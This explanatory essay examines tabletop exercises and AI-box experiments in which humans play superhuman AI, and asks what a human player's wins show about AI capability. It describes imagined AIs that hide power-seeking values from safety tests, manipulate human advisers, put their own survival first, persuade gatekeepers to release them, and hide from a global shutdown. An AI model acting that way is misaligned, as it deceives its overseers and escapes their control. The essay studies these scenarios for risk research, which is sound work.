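# Human role-players as stand-ins for superhuman AI systems

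## How games put a person in the role of an AI

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based game in which people play the actors in a scenario and a facilitator says what follows from their moves. The form comes from emergency planning. The entry *Tabletop exercises* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes an informal meeting where members of an emergency team talk through their roles and responses, usually with a facilitator's help. Researchers who study advanced AI use such exercises to think about what governments and AI companies might do as the technology improves. In some of them, one participant, the AI player, stands in for an AI system that the scenario assumes to be far more capable than any person. Nobody can draw on experience of this role, as a fire chief can when playing a fire chief.

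AI researcher Steven Adler played an AI in a simulation that he described in "A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk", published in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in June 2025. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. The people playing the US President and the President's chief of staff sat across from Adler, and a man who represented the whole AI safety community sat to his left. Each round lasted 30 minutes and stood for a few months. Adler's character grew more capable from round to round, including at training even more powerful AI systems.

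Adler first rolled dice to set the values of the AI he was playing. The rolls gave him an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it had to choose between them. "I'm not actually a superintelligence," he wrote, and he guessed that a real one would come up with better plans than any of his.

### The AI 2027 exercise

Adler was playing the AI 2027 exercise. It was designed by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. In 2025 the group published a forecast, also called *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors and far surpass human researchers by the end of 2027. The game and the forecast have influenced each other. According to *AI 2027*, about 25 tabletop exercises informed the written scenario. In any of those early exercises where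 a person played the AI, that person's guesses about how an AI would behave may have influenced a widely read forecast.

The group's *About Us* page reports over 30 runs of the exercise, with players from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as congressional staffers and journalists. It says the exercise lasts four hours and takes 8 to 14 players. Other groups have adapted the format. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes a version that 19 leaders of the animal movement played in Warsaw in September 2025 to see how their campaigns would fare.

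The game starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when a US company has just built a superhuman coder, a system that programs better than the best human programmers. China has stolen the system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs its own copy. The designers start there because they consider it the last point at which their forecast feels at all robust. This is awkward for the person playing the AI, whose character is already the better programmer at the start. The gap between them grows over the afternoon, since most runs end with the development of superintelligence.

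A later edition starts in January 2028 with a system that works like a remote employee. It codes as well as its developer's best engineers and matches human experts at a growing range of other tasks. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event listing from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, sets out the rules. Participants play the US government, the leadership and the safety team of a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and "the AIs themselves". Each acts as that actor realistically would, given what it knows and what it stands to gain. A turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months, so a session of three to four hours allows at most eight turns, or two simulated years.

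The facilitator in this edition, called "Reality", plays everyone whom no participant plays and rules on contested moves, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. These rulings can be drastic. In *AI #92*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) describes playing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in a session at a conference in November 2024. A die roll settled a struggle for control of the combined US AI project. Altman lost, and Mowshowitz continued the game as Elon Musk.

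### What the AI player may do

Like the player in the role of President, the AI player announces an action, and the facilitator rules on it if someone contests it. But the AI character works inside the companies and governments that the other participants are playing. In one later session, once the AIs had passed a certain level of ability, every important human character had to have AI advisers, and the AI player used each quarrel among the humans to advance the AIs' goals.

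Much of what an AI player asks for is trust, which can be surprisingly easy to get. Mowshowitz concluded that the human players in his own session would all hand their decisions over to the AIs, because anyone who refused would lose to someone who didn't. The AIs would need no manipulation beyond appearing helpful and aligned.

The person playing the AI has a reason to appear aligned only if the other players can't see the dice roll that sets the AI's values. The others then have to discover those values within the game, for example by running the safety tests that a company would run on a new model. In the session with the AI advisers, the American companies ran such tests but failed to discover that their AI wanted power. The AI kept to certain ethical limits, and the companies tested mainly for flagrant misdeeds that it would not have committed.

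*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* (2026), an essay by a game designer, proposes keeping the AI's current capabilities private as well as its values. It argues that people fear a hostile superintelligence because it is likely to sneak up on them. The essay followed a playtest of *The Endgame*, a game by D. Scott Phoenix for about 40 people, with a team of three playing the AI. The players could not agree on what the AI team represented. Some thought it was an autonomous system, and others thought it was a group of human criminals who had obtained a powerful model. Designers therefore need to define the AI's role, even though they can rely on players to know what a President does.

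The freedom to try anything also makes the facilitator's job harder. One commenter on the essay, who had played both *The Endgame* and the AI Futures exercise, wished for a reliable response to players' creative strategies and felt that both games were limited mainly by the facilitator's time to make quick, ad hoc calls. This matters more for the AI than for any other role. A former official can tell a facilitator how the Pentagon would react to a cyberattack, but nobody can say from experience what a superintelligence would do.

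### Where the AI's values come from

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. It need not be malicious. Adler's character, for example, had nothing against people but would still have put its own survival ahead of theirs. Adler and the AI Futures team believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the exercise uses dice to decide whether its AI does.

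The die roll that sets the AIs' values can decide how the game ends. In Mowshowitz's session, the roll gave the AIs values close to true morality, and he credited it for the good ending. He thought misaligned AIs were far more likely in such a scenario, and expected that with them the game would have ended badly one way or another, because the pause the humans agreed on at the end was too loose to work. The share of games that end in disaster therefore can't be read as the odds of a real one, because the designers set at least a good part of that share when they decided what each number on the die would mean.

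In a later version of the exercise, the AI player draws the AI's goals from a distribution that contains aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two. The power-seeking AI with ethical limits had one of these combinations, which included obedience to its specification, the document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. The players used OpenAI's real specification as their reference. To the extent that the AI wanted to obey, it put principles such as human rights first and its system prompt, the standing instructions written by a model's operator, second. So when a power struggle broke out inside one of the American companies, it mattered who had physical control of the computers and could write that prompt. An AI played as a simple villain would not have led to this turn in the story. Mixed goals are also harder to play, because the player has to keep several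 motives in mind at once and decide which gives way.

The humans' starting position also varies. The game with the mixed goals featured a competent Chinese government that was alarmed about AI, and the AIs won easily. The humans had won just as easily in a game where the alarmed and competent government was American and led an international agreement to pause AI development. That set-up resembles *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal the AI Futures Project published in 2026. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the proposal as a call for the United States and China to halt frontier research together for a time. Two games prove very little, but they are a reason to be careful about crediting the AI player with a victory that may have resulted from the opening position.

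Dice are a sensible way to choose an AI system's disposition, meaning what it tends to do when it has the chance. Its capabilities, meaning what it can do, are harder to represent. Rulings can supply some of them. For example, a facilitator may declare that a cyberattack succeeds although nobody present could carry one out. But the facilitator needs a move to rule on, and neither rulings nor dice can produce a plan that nobody in the room has thought of.

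### A game with no AI player

*Intelligence Rising* avoids the difficulty by having no one play the AI. Teams play states, chiefly the United States and China, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The game grew out of role-plays that Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) presented in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play*. According to the game's page on the website of CSER, a research centre at Cambridge that studies existential risk, it began as free-form play in two-year turns, with an expert facilitator resolving the players' actions. The project has since gone through five versions, including an online role-play and an educational board game. In one session, teams spent "talent" on research and took two further actions each turn using resources such as budget and soft power, while a shared board listed the papers and products that research could unlock.

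The game ends when transformative AI emerges, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of an industrial revolution. No participant plays the AI, and a dice roll for safety decides the outcome.

This game has the more substantial written record. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) drew on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years, almost 200 hours of play. These games are useful for studying how people in the roles of governments and companies treat one another in a race. They provide no evidence about how well a person can imitate an advanced AI, because imitating one isn't part of the game.

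Whether someone has to play the AI depends on when the dice are rolled. In Intelligence Rising, the safety roll comes at the end, so nobody has to imagine what a mind better than their own would do next, and the players never face an opponent that hides its aims or bides its time. In the AI 2027 exercise, the roll comes first, and a person then has to spend hours deciding how an AI with a given set of values would act.

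In *The Treacherous Turn*, everyone except the game master plays the AI together. *The Treacherous Turn is finished* describes a starter scenario in which the players are a game-playing AI in an unfamiliar environment, where the score counts expressions of human happiness and they try to maximize it. Because the scenario sets the goal, the players can put all their effort into scheming.

Designers who want an active AI without a human playing it can also script its behaviour in advance, as in the rogue-agent scenario of RAND's *Infinite Potential*. Or they can give the role to a language model, an AI system trained to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

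### What the stand-in has to stand in for

"Superhuman" means better than the best humans at a stated task. A chess program is superhuman at chess but useless for other tasks. The forecast behind the exercise specifies the task at each stage. *AISN #51*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, lists the stages as a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and then a superintelligent AI researcher. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

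The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), described three forms that such a system could take:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom imagined a copy of a human mind that runs ten thousand times faster than a brain. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of a great many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, vastly outstrips anything that exists now. No single member has to be remarkable.
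- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

A designer can roughly imitate an AI's speed by giving the AI player extra time, and its numbers by adding people to the AI's team. A commenter on the megagame essay suggested letting an online crowd play the AI, since the crowd could work together and get through far more than the players in the room. Designers have no similar way to imitate a superhuman quality of thinking, because if some ideas are beyond every human mind, even a team of forty clever people can't reach them.

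In play, the AI character's superiority has to show up as strategy, speed and persuasive power, and the AI 2027 exercise handles these very differently. The player has to think of the strategy, which is what troubled Adler. The AI player gets no advantage in speed, having the same half-hour as the President to decide what to do with the next few months.

The person playing an AI can try to persuade the other participants in conversation, or can announce that the AI persuades somebody and wait for the facilitator to rule on whether it succeeds. The first method depends on the player's own persuasiveness, and the second on the facilitator's opinion of how persuasive AI systems will become, which is one of the things people might have hoped to learn from the game. Mowshowitz found that the point at which the AIs became superhuman at persuasion had a big effect on how play unfolded. A participant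 in the game with the alarmed Chinese government came away thinking that AIs could take over the world by persuasion early on, before they were superhuman at it, but was not sure that real systems would be as persuasive as the ones in the game.

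## The argument that human play sets a lower bound

Adler guessed that a real superintelligence would come up with better plans than his. That is a reason to distrust his game as a forecast, but it also suggests a way to learn from the game. If someone of ordinary ability plays the AI and talks the President into handing over a data centre, a more capable AI could presumably do it too. The person's success would then set a lower bound on the AI's capability, which may be much higher.

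The argument became famous through the AI-box experiment, in which one person plays an AI confined to a computer and tries, using only text, to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to release it. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer who posts as Datawitch describes losing to a housemate called Ra, who played the AI. Datawitch accepted that the game differs from containing a real AI, but thought that wins by AI players with "such massive handicaps" were "at least weak evidence" that a superintelligence could get out.

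Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who devised the experiment in 2002, has applied the same reasoning to plans that nobody has played out. *Contra EY*, an essay disputing his views, quotes him calling one scenario for how an AI could kill everyone his "lower-bound model". If a human can think of a plan, a smarter system can think of that plan or a better one. But thinking of a plan is easier than carrying it out, and a written scenario, unlike a game, has no opponent to resist the plan.

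### What the argument assumes

Call the player's achievement X. It might be getting out of the box, or splitting an alliance between two governments. To get from "the player achieved X in the game" to "a more capable AI could achieve X in reality", one needs three premises:

1. Inclusion: the AI can do whatever the player did.
2. Resistance: the opponents in the game resisted at least as hard as real ones would.
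3. Faithful world: the rulings allowed nothing that reality forbids.

A bank that hires an amateur to test its vault relies on the same premises. If the amateur gets in, the bank should worry about professionals, unless the amateur had help from an employee, the guards knew about the drill and didn't respond, or the vault door was a wooden mock-up.

If all three premises hold, the conclusion follows with certainty, and a single win is enough to establish it. The argument still works if the player's task is harder than the AI's would be, for example because of a short time limit or a slow human brain. Only errors in the player's favour weaken it. This tolerance for handicaps is the argument's main attraction, because a human stand-in for a superintelligence has many of them.

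The conclusion concerns capability only. A forecast that an AI *will* achieve X needs a fourth premise, that the AI would try, and the games don't test it. In the AI 2027 exercise, a dice roll determines the AI's values, and the rules of the AI-box experiment require the player to want to get out. A real system would have to meet conditions that a player meets by instruction. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an essay on the EA Forum, includes two of them. The AI must care enough about some outcome for power to be useful in promoting it, and it must care over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and for the power to be used. Someone who is certain that an AI could do X, but thinks there is only a 10% chance it would try, should put the chance of X at no more than 10%.

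### Uneven abilities

Inclusion, the premise that a more capable system can do whatever a less capable person did, would be safe if capability were a single quantity, like height. But AI systems are what researchers call "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a jagged system as one with pockets of high competence and holes of high error, so it can be very good on average and still fail at a particular task. People who call a system more capable than the player usually mean that it is better on average, but inclusion requires it to match the player in every skill the player used. A political manoeuvre in a tabletop exercise may take half a dozen different skills, and a weakness in any one of them could make the manoeuvre fail.

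The weaknesses of AI systems have been changing quickly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, described systems that simple errors could derail mid-project and that still produced false statements. By November, Ethan Mollick was writing in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness of Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, was no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, which made it harder to describe. He judged the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer.

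Mollick's definition explicitly leaves out interacting with other people. That is reasonable for his purposes, but such interaction is most of what an AI player does in a tabletop exercise.

There is some evidence that AI models are weakest at social understanding. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about images and video clips that people can answer at a glance. One clip shows a person who stops running after a bus, and the question is why. The human participants got 93.1% right, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. Questions about people's intentions, roles and relations were the hardest category for 21 of the 25 models, and on these Astra scored 46.1% against 89.1% for the humans.

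Someone playing an AI across a table from the President reads the other players' reactions all afternoon without noticing. If the chief of staff frowns, they change the subject.

The researchers kept a question only if all its reviewers agreed on the answer, which selects for things that people are good at. The test therefore identifies a weakness in AI models but doesn't measure how common such weaknesses are. This weakness is also shrinking, since GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored only 30%.

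*FriendBench* (2026) further complicates the argument. It asks models and people to judge whether two people in a recording are friends or strangers. The best models matched the human raters overall, but their top accuracy was 66.7% with or without video, whereas people picked up useful cues from what they saw.

This suggests that the inclusion premise, as stated, is stronger than the argument needs. The AI needs only some way to reach the same result as the player. If the player won by reading the President's face, an AI might win by reading the President's email. So if the AI lacks one of the player's skills, the premise is false, but the conclusion may still be true. The burden of proof then shifts to anyone claiming the lower bound, who has to name a substitute for each missing skill and argue that it would work as well.

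It is hard to name a substitute for some skills, including good judgement about what other people want. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what its user wanted. The same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had tested those two models and four others on real tasks from its own work. All six, including the two at the top of Epoch's general capability index, fell short of the standard it sets for an employee. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a review from that November, likewise found reliability still insufficient in complex real-world tasks. A tabletop player who is merely a competent professional may therefore do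 things that the best current systems do unreliably.

A defender of the bound can reply that it concerns future systems, and that a superintelligence can, almost by definition, do whatever a human player can. That is correct, but it supports the bound only for systems that fit the definition. The AI 2027 exercise begins with a superhuman coder, and an AI that is brilliant at programming or AI research could still be hopeless at corporate politics. If the AI player outwits a chief executive in the first turn, it is most doubtful that a real AI at that stage could do the same. By the last turn the AI is a superintelligence, so it is fairly safe to assume it could match the human player, but its successes then depend much more on what the facilitator allows.

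A commenter on Datawitch's post complained that they could think of no way to win if they had to sound like GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Another replied that the game is about a future superhuman system. If the system is weaker than the player at a task, human play overstates what the AI could do and sets an upper bound instead. When the AI's abilities are uneven, a single game can overstate its tact while understating its programming ability.

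### The player's face and friends

Some of a player's advantages have nothing to do with intelligence. A player in a tabletop exercise has a face and a voice, and knows from growing up among people what embarrasses or frightens an official. Often the player also has a professional reputation that the others in the room respect.

Ra had lived with Datawitch, the gatekeeper, and knew Datawitch well, although they played from separate rooms and communicated only by typing. The objection is that an AI would lack this familiarity. Datawitch replies that an AI would also know the gatekeeper well if it could read every chat log in which Datawitch had confided in a friend. That seems right about knowledge but is less convincing about trust. You can learn what someone fears by reading their private messages, but that doesn't make them feel that you are on their side, and Datawitch finished the game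 glad that Ra was. An AI might earn that sort of trust over months of useful service, but the game doesn't show that it would.

Friendship can also make the player's job harder. Another commenter had played gatekeeper against a friend and won easily, and attributed this partly to unspoken norms between them. The commenter was unwilling to face a stranger who had days to prepare and permission to be as cruel as possible, and admitted that they might lose. If friends hold back, their wins are more impressive than they look. It is hard to tell which effect was larger in any given game without knowing what was said. Playing against strangers would remove both.

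### Opponents with little to lose

The AI player promised the gatekeeper $10 for holding out in Yudkowsky's first game and $20 in his second. Datawitch and Ra played for no money. One commenter pointed out that Datawitch knew no dangerous AI would go free. Others suspected that gatekeepers give in because they don't take the game seriously, or because they want an AI win to make the public take AI safety more seriously. One offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could talk them into letting the AI out.

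Tabletop exercises have the same problem. The person playing the President faces no real consequences for a bad decision, and may prefer an interesting game to a cautious one. Refusing every offer from the AI for four hours is sensible behavior for a President, but it will bore the other players.

Datawitch replied that the stakes are lower but the gatekeeper's task is also much easier. The gatekeeper has to hold out for only two hours, while a real one would do it as a full-time job with no end date. A real AI might also escape by copying itself to another computer, while the player can win only if the gatekeeper agrees. And the player isn't superintelligent. Datawitch admitted that these differences don't necessarily balance out. A true lower bound wouldn't require them to, so having to weigh a half-hearted gatekeeper against a short time limit makes the result an estimate.

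I would be wrong to assume, however, that real people always resist harder than players.

The gatekeeper in an AI-box experiment knows that the AI is trying to get out and has resolved to stop it. Datawitch observed that nobody tries to box AI systems in practice, and that OpenAI and Google gave theirs free access to the internet within months of launch. In a tabletop exercise, everyone can see which participant is playing the AI and will be at least a little suspicious. A real official who receives a helpful memo drafted by an AI has no such warning, which makes real people less careful than players, although high stakes have the opposite effect.

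Institutions also help people resist persuasion. One commenter compared the AI-box game to a prison, where inmates try to talk their way past guards every day and almost always fail. Guards have colleagues, procedures and a job to lose. Yudkowsky's rules remove these supports by giving a single gatekeeper sole power over the release and forbidding them to consult real friends during the game. A win against one isolated person therefore sets no lower bound on what an AI could do against a committee of gatekeepers, which Yudkowsky listed as a possible variant. The prison comparison is also limited because prisoners are no cleverer than their guards, so their failures are little evidence of how a cleverer inmate would do.

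Real defenders may also have AI systems. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026), organisations that work on cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 and is Anthropic's most capable model for that work. If a player outwits three people representing the Pentagon, that doesn't show the player could outwit them if they had Mythos.

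How much AI assistance helps the defenders depends on whether the assistant is loyal to them. The humans in the tabletop session with AI advisers would have been better off without them. If a defender's assistant is a copy of the attacker, the defence may be weaker than the one in the game. But an independent system that does what its users want may make the defence far stronger, and a player's win over unaided humans would then be much weaker evidence that a superhuman AI would win.

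### Generous rulings

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game played by well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI openly went rogue, and the players responded by unplugging every server in the world. They still lost, because the shutdown took a few months and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and rebuild its power, through social engineering, hacking or "something we'd never even think of".

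That last step is no evidence for a lower bound, because nobody in the room found the winning move. The AI won because the players believed that a superintelligence would find one. That belief may well be true, but citing the game to support it would be circular. The months that the humans took to shut everything down are more informative, because people in the room had to make the decisions involved.

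The AI-box rules also favor the AI player in other ways. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and the game treats the cure as real. The AI player also supplies the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, including an inspection of the AI's source code. Yudkowsky justifies this by saying that the AI is advanced enough to rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. A superintelligence may have these abilities, but a win under these rules applies only to an AI that has them.

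The same rules are strict in other ways. The player can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release, or by getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a device that a real AI could obviously use to escape. This strictness doesn't weaken the lower bound, since it only makes the player's task harder, but it doesn't offset the advantage of the free cancer cure either.

A better remedy is to state the facilitator's rulings as conditions of the conclusion. Suppose a facilitator rules that the AI has broken into every phone in Washington, and the player then uses the contents to win over Congress. The game gives some reason to think that an AI with those contents could win over Congress, provided that the players representing its members resisted as real ones would. It doesn't show that an AI could get the contents, which is a question for people who know about phone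 security.

Some rulings look less generous as time passes. A few years ago, a facilitator who let the AI run a thousand coordinated copies of itself would have been speculating. Hindustan Times now reports an experiment in which Fable 5.2, asked by an Anthropic engineer to design an operating system, directed more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working one.

The most common generous ruling is easy to overlook because nobody announces it. When a turn covers three months, the player says what the AI does over that time, and it happens. This shows that a person can think of the plan in half an hour, but the AI's persistence in carrying it out is assumed. AI systems have often been worst at such sustained work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on research tasks in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high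 as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. The comparison predates the current models, and the eight days of work on the operating system suggest that this weakness is shrinking too. But a game that compresses three months into thirty minutes would not reveal the weakness even if it were still there.

### Why a win counts for more than a loss

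Since each of the three premises can fail, a win is only evidence that an AI could do X. The following example shows how to judge the strength of that evidence, using invented numbers because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that before the game you think there is a 50% chance that the AI can do X. The player is less capable than the AI, so even if the AI can do X, the player wins only 30% of the time. If the AI can't do X, the player still wins 5% of the time, because the gatekeeper was a friend, or the President was bored, or the facilitator was kind. Call these false wins. Now imagine 1,000 such games, half of them about things that the AI can do:

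| Illustrative numbers | AI can do X | AI cannot do X | Chance that the AI can do X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player wins | 150 games | 25 games | 150 of 175, about 86% |
| Player loses | 350 games | 475 games | 350 of 825, about 42% |

A win raises your estimate that the AI can do X from 50% to about 86%, while a loss lowers it only to about 42%. This is because a win is six times as likely if the AI can do X (30% against 5%), whereas a loss is likely either way (70% against 95%). People expect an ordinary person to fail at a superhuman task, so they learn little from seeing it happen.

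The result depends heavily on the rate of false wins. With no false wins, one win would raise the estimate to 100%, which is the lower-bound argument in its pure form. With a rate of 15%, a win raises it to 67%. If the false-win rate is also 30%, the estimate stays at 50%, because a win is equally likely whether or not the AI can do X.

So a designer who wants wins to be informative should spend less effort on finding a brilliant player and more on preventing false wins, by using opponents who are strangers to the player and have something to lose, and a facilitator who rules strictly. A brilliant player makes losses more informative. If the player would win 90% of the time when the AI can do X, and the false-win rate is again 5%, a loss lowers the estimate to about 10%. However, no person can nearly always do what a superintelligence can do.

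Outsiders have little idea how often wins in the AI-box games are false, because the rules keep the conversations secret. One commenter on Datawitch's post proposed that a trusted third party read the log and report only a few facts, such as whether the AI player had bribed the gatekeeper or the gatekeeper had given in to publicise AI safety. Datawitch had a decent reason for secrecy, having said things not meant for publication, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without it. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

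Unreported games are a further problem. A commenter who had won as gatekeeper but hadn't written about it wondered whether others had done the same. With the same invented numbers and a false-win rate of 5%, suppose that ten similar pairs play independently and exactly one AI player wins. A reader who hears only about that game will raise their estimate that an AI could do X from 50% to 86%, but one who hears about all ten should lower it to about 28%, because if an AI could do X, about three of the ten AI players would be expected to win. Each loss is weak evidence, but nine of them outweigh the win. Datawitch thought a single win was enough to make the point, given the player's handicaps, but that is true only if false wins never happen. If they do, the number of people who played and lost matters a good deal.

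## The AI-box experiments

Around 2002, Yudkowsky kept hearing the same plan for making a dangerous AI harmless. Its developers would keep it on sealed hardware, where it could communicate only with its programmers through a single text channel, until they were convinced it was safe. He thought the programmers were the weak point, because a "transhuman" AI, meaning one that thinks faster and better than a person, would persuade somebody to let it out no matter how good the hardware was.

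In *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) described how the conversation tended to continue. The other person would say that they could always refuse to let the AI out, and that they couldn't imagine anything even a transhuman mind might say to change that. Nobody had a transhuman AI to test this with, so Yudkowsky offered to play one, with the other person as gatekeeper. They would talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could resolve beforehand to believe anything at all. If the AI was still in its box at the end, Yudkowsky would pay $10.

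The game tests the confidence of people who doubt that an AI could talk them into releasing it. Someone who says that no mind could persuade them is also claiming that no human could, and one evening's conversation can disprove that. Yudkowsky's policy was therefore to play only with people who wanted to use a box to contain transhuman AI and who said they couldn't imagine how it would persuade them to let it out. Because the players are all human, the game can't show directly what a transhuman mind could do.

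### The protocol

The two games of 2002 had hardly any rules, though the players agreed on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote the protocol that later players have used. He says he had voluntarily followed its rules for the AI player in both games, and he wished he had thought of the rules for the gatekeeper earlier.

Under the protocol, the AI player may lie and is free of the ethical limits that normally apply to persuasion. If the player claims to be simulating an honest AI, the gatekeeper can't tell whether that is true, and even a phone call outside the game to vouch for the AI's honesty may be a trick. The one firm limit is that the player can't make real offers or threats, such as promising the gatekeeper $100 after the game, though the AI may promise anything within the game. The only real money involved is the "handicap", a sum fixed in advance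 that the AI player pays if the gatekeeper keeps the AI in the box.

The gatekeeper's main duty is to keep talking until the agreed time is up. The gatekeeper may otherwise resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character, and settles any dispute about the rules. The AI player can lose early only by conceding, and can keep playing past the agreed time for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to talk. Several games have run well past two hours for this reason.

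A release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to let the AI out. Under the protocol, the loser announces the result, so the gatekeeper reports a release and the AI player reports a failure. This makes the report somewhat more believable, because the player making it is admitting a loss. Neither player may reveal anything else about the conversation unless both consent.

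### The published games

Yudkowsky played first against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and then against David McFadzean in July. Both let him out. McFadzean knew when he played that Russell had lost.

People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could convince them to let him out of the box. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he says that he checked that the challengers could afford the loss and played three more games. He won the first and lost the other two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He also doubted that these challengers were the people the game was meant for, because they seemed curious rather than sincerely convinced that a transhuman AI would fail.

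Yudkowsky's protocol page still lists only the two wins. *AI-box experiment*, an entry in a wiki openly hostile to him, points out the omission and names Russell Wallace as one of the two gatekeepers who held out. Wallace reported taking the question of release seriously throughout, but added, "at no point was I on the verge of doing it". The entry also says that Yudkowsky beat his own acolytes and lost to outsiders, but gives no source.

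Tuxedage, a pseudonymous member of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, played the longest series of games after Yudkowsky's. He lost his first game as the AI in January 2013, against the gatekeeper MixedNuts. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes two more games he played about seven months later. In one he was the gatekeeper, and his opponent, Fjoelsvider, conceded after 80 minutes. In the other he was the AI, and SoundLogic, a stranger who had won every previous game as gatekeeper, released him.

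One victory might have been luck, so Tuxedage sold two more games to the highest bidders. He lost both. The first gatekeeper, Alexei, held out for two and a half hours, and the second, who stayed anonymous, for five. A later win against another anonymous gatekeeper brought his record as the AI to two wins in five games. He gave his record as three wins and three losses because he included the game he won as gatekeeper.

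Other reports come from people who played only once or twice. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a defeat after two hours and 20 minutes. pinkgothic's *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015) describes a game that the gatekeeper lost. The 2024 game in which Datawitch released a housemate, Ra, lasted about four hours.

| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Released? |
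|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 to the gatekeeper for holding out | Yes |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 to the gatekeeper for holding out | Yes |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Not named in his account | Thousands of dollars offered for a release | Yes |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Two gatekeepers, one of them reportedly Russell Wallace | Thousands of dollars offered for a release | No (two games) |
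| January 2013 | Tuxedage | MixedNuts | Not reported | No |
| About September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | None reported | No, the AI player conceded |
| About September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 more for a release | Yes |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 for a release | No |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 for a release | No |
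| After September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Not reported | Yes |
| About 2015 | A friend of the gatekeeper | A commenter on Datawitch's post | None reported | No |
| 2015 | Reported by pinkgothic | Not named | Not reported | Yes |
| Undated | Author of *I played as AI in AI Box* | Anonymous | None reported | No |
| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | Yes |

### Why seven out of fifteen is not a success rate

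The table lists fifteen games, and the gatekeeper released the AI in seven. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage played the AI in ten of the fifteen, so the total mostly reflects how two unusually determined players did. Nobody knows how many other games have been played. The table therefore doesn't show that a human playing the AI gets out about half the time.

Some games are missing from the table because nobody wrote them up, including SoundLogic's earlier games as gatekeeper, all of them wins. When Alexei complained that people "just keep letting the AI out", Tuxedage replied that AI wins were the exception among "many many" games, and that as far as he knew only he and Yudkowsky had managed it. (He later added a link to one other.) A commenter on the frustrated AI player's post claimed to be undefeated as gatekeeper, without saying against whom. Most of the missing games are probably ones in which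 the AI stayed in its box, because a gatekeeper who loses has more to write about than one who holds out for two hours against a dull opponent.

The missing games may not all have gone the same way, though. Another commenter on Tuxedage's post remembered reading about a blogger who played a series against people from outside the LessWrong community and was released by all but one gatekeeper. The commenter called this memory "extremely fallible" and couldn't find the source. If the series happened as remembered, adding it would be enough to change the table's balance, so the balance means little.

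As a remedy, Yudkowsky had suggested in 2002 that players should announce the game and the handicap on a public forum before they start. If everyone did so, readers would know the total number of games and could see how many had no reported result. Datawitch and Ra told a few friends about their game and agreed that Datawitch would post about it afterwards. This is much better than nothing, but it doesn't help anyone count the pairs who made no such agreement.

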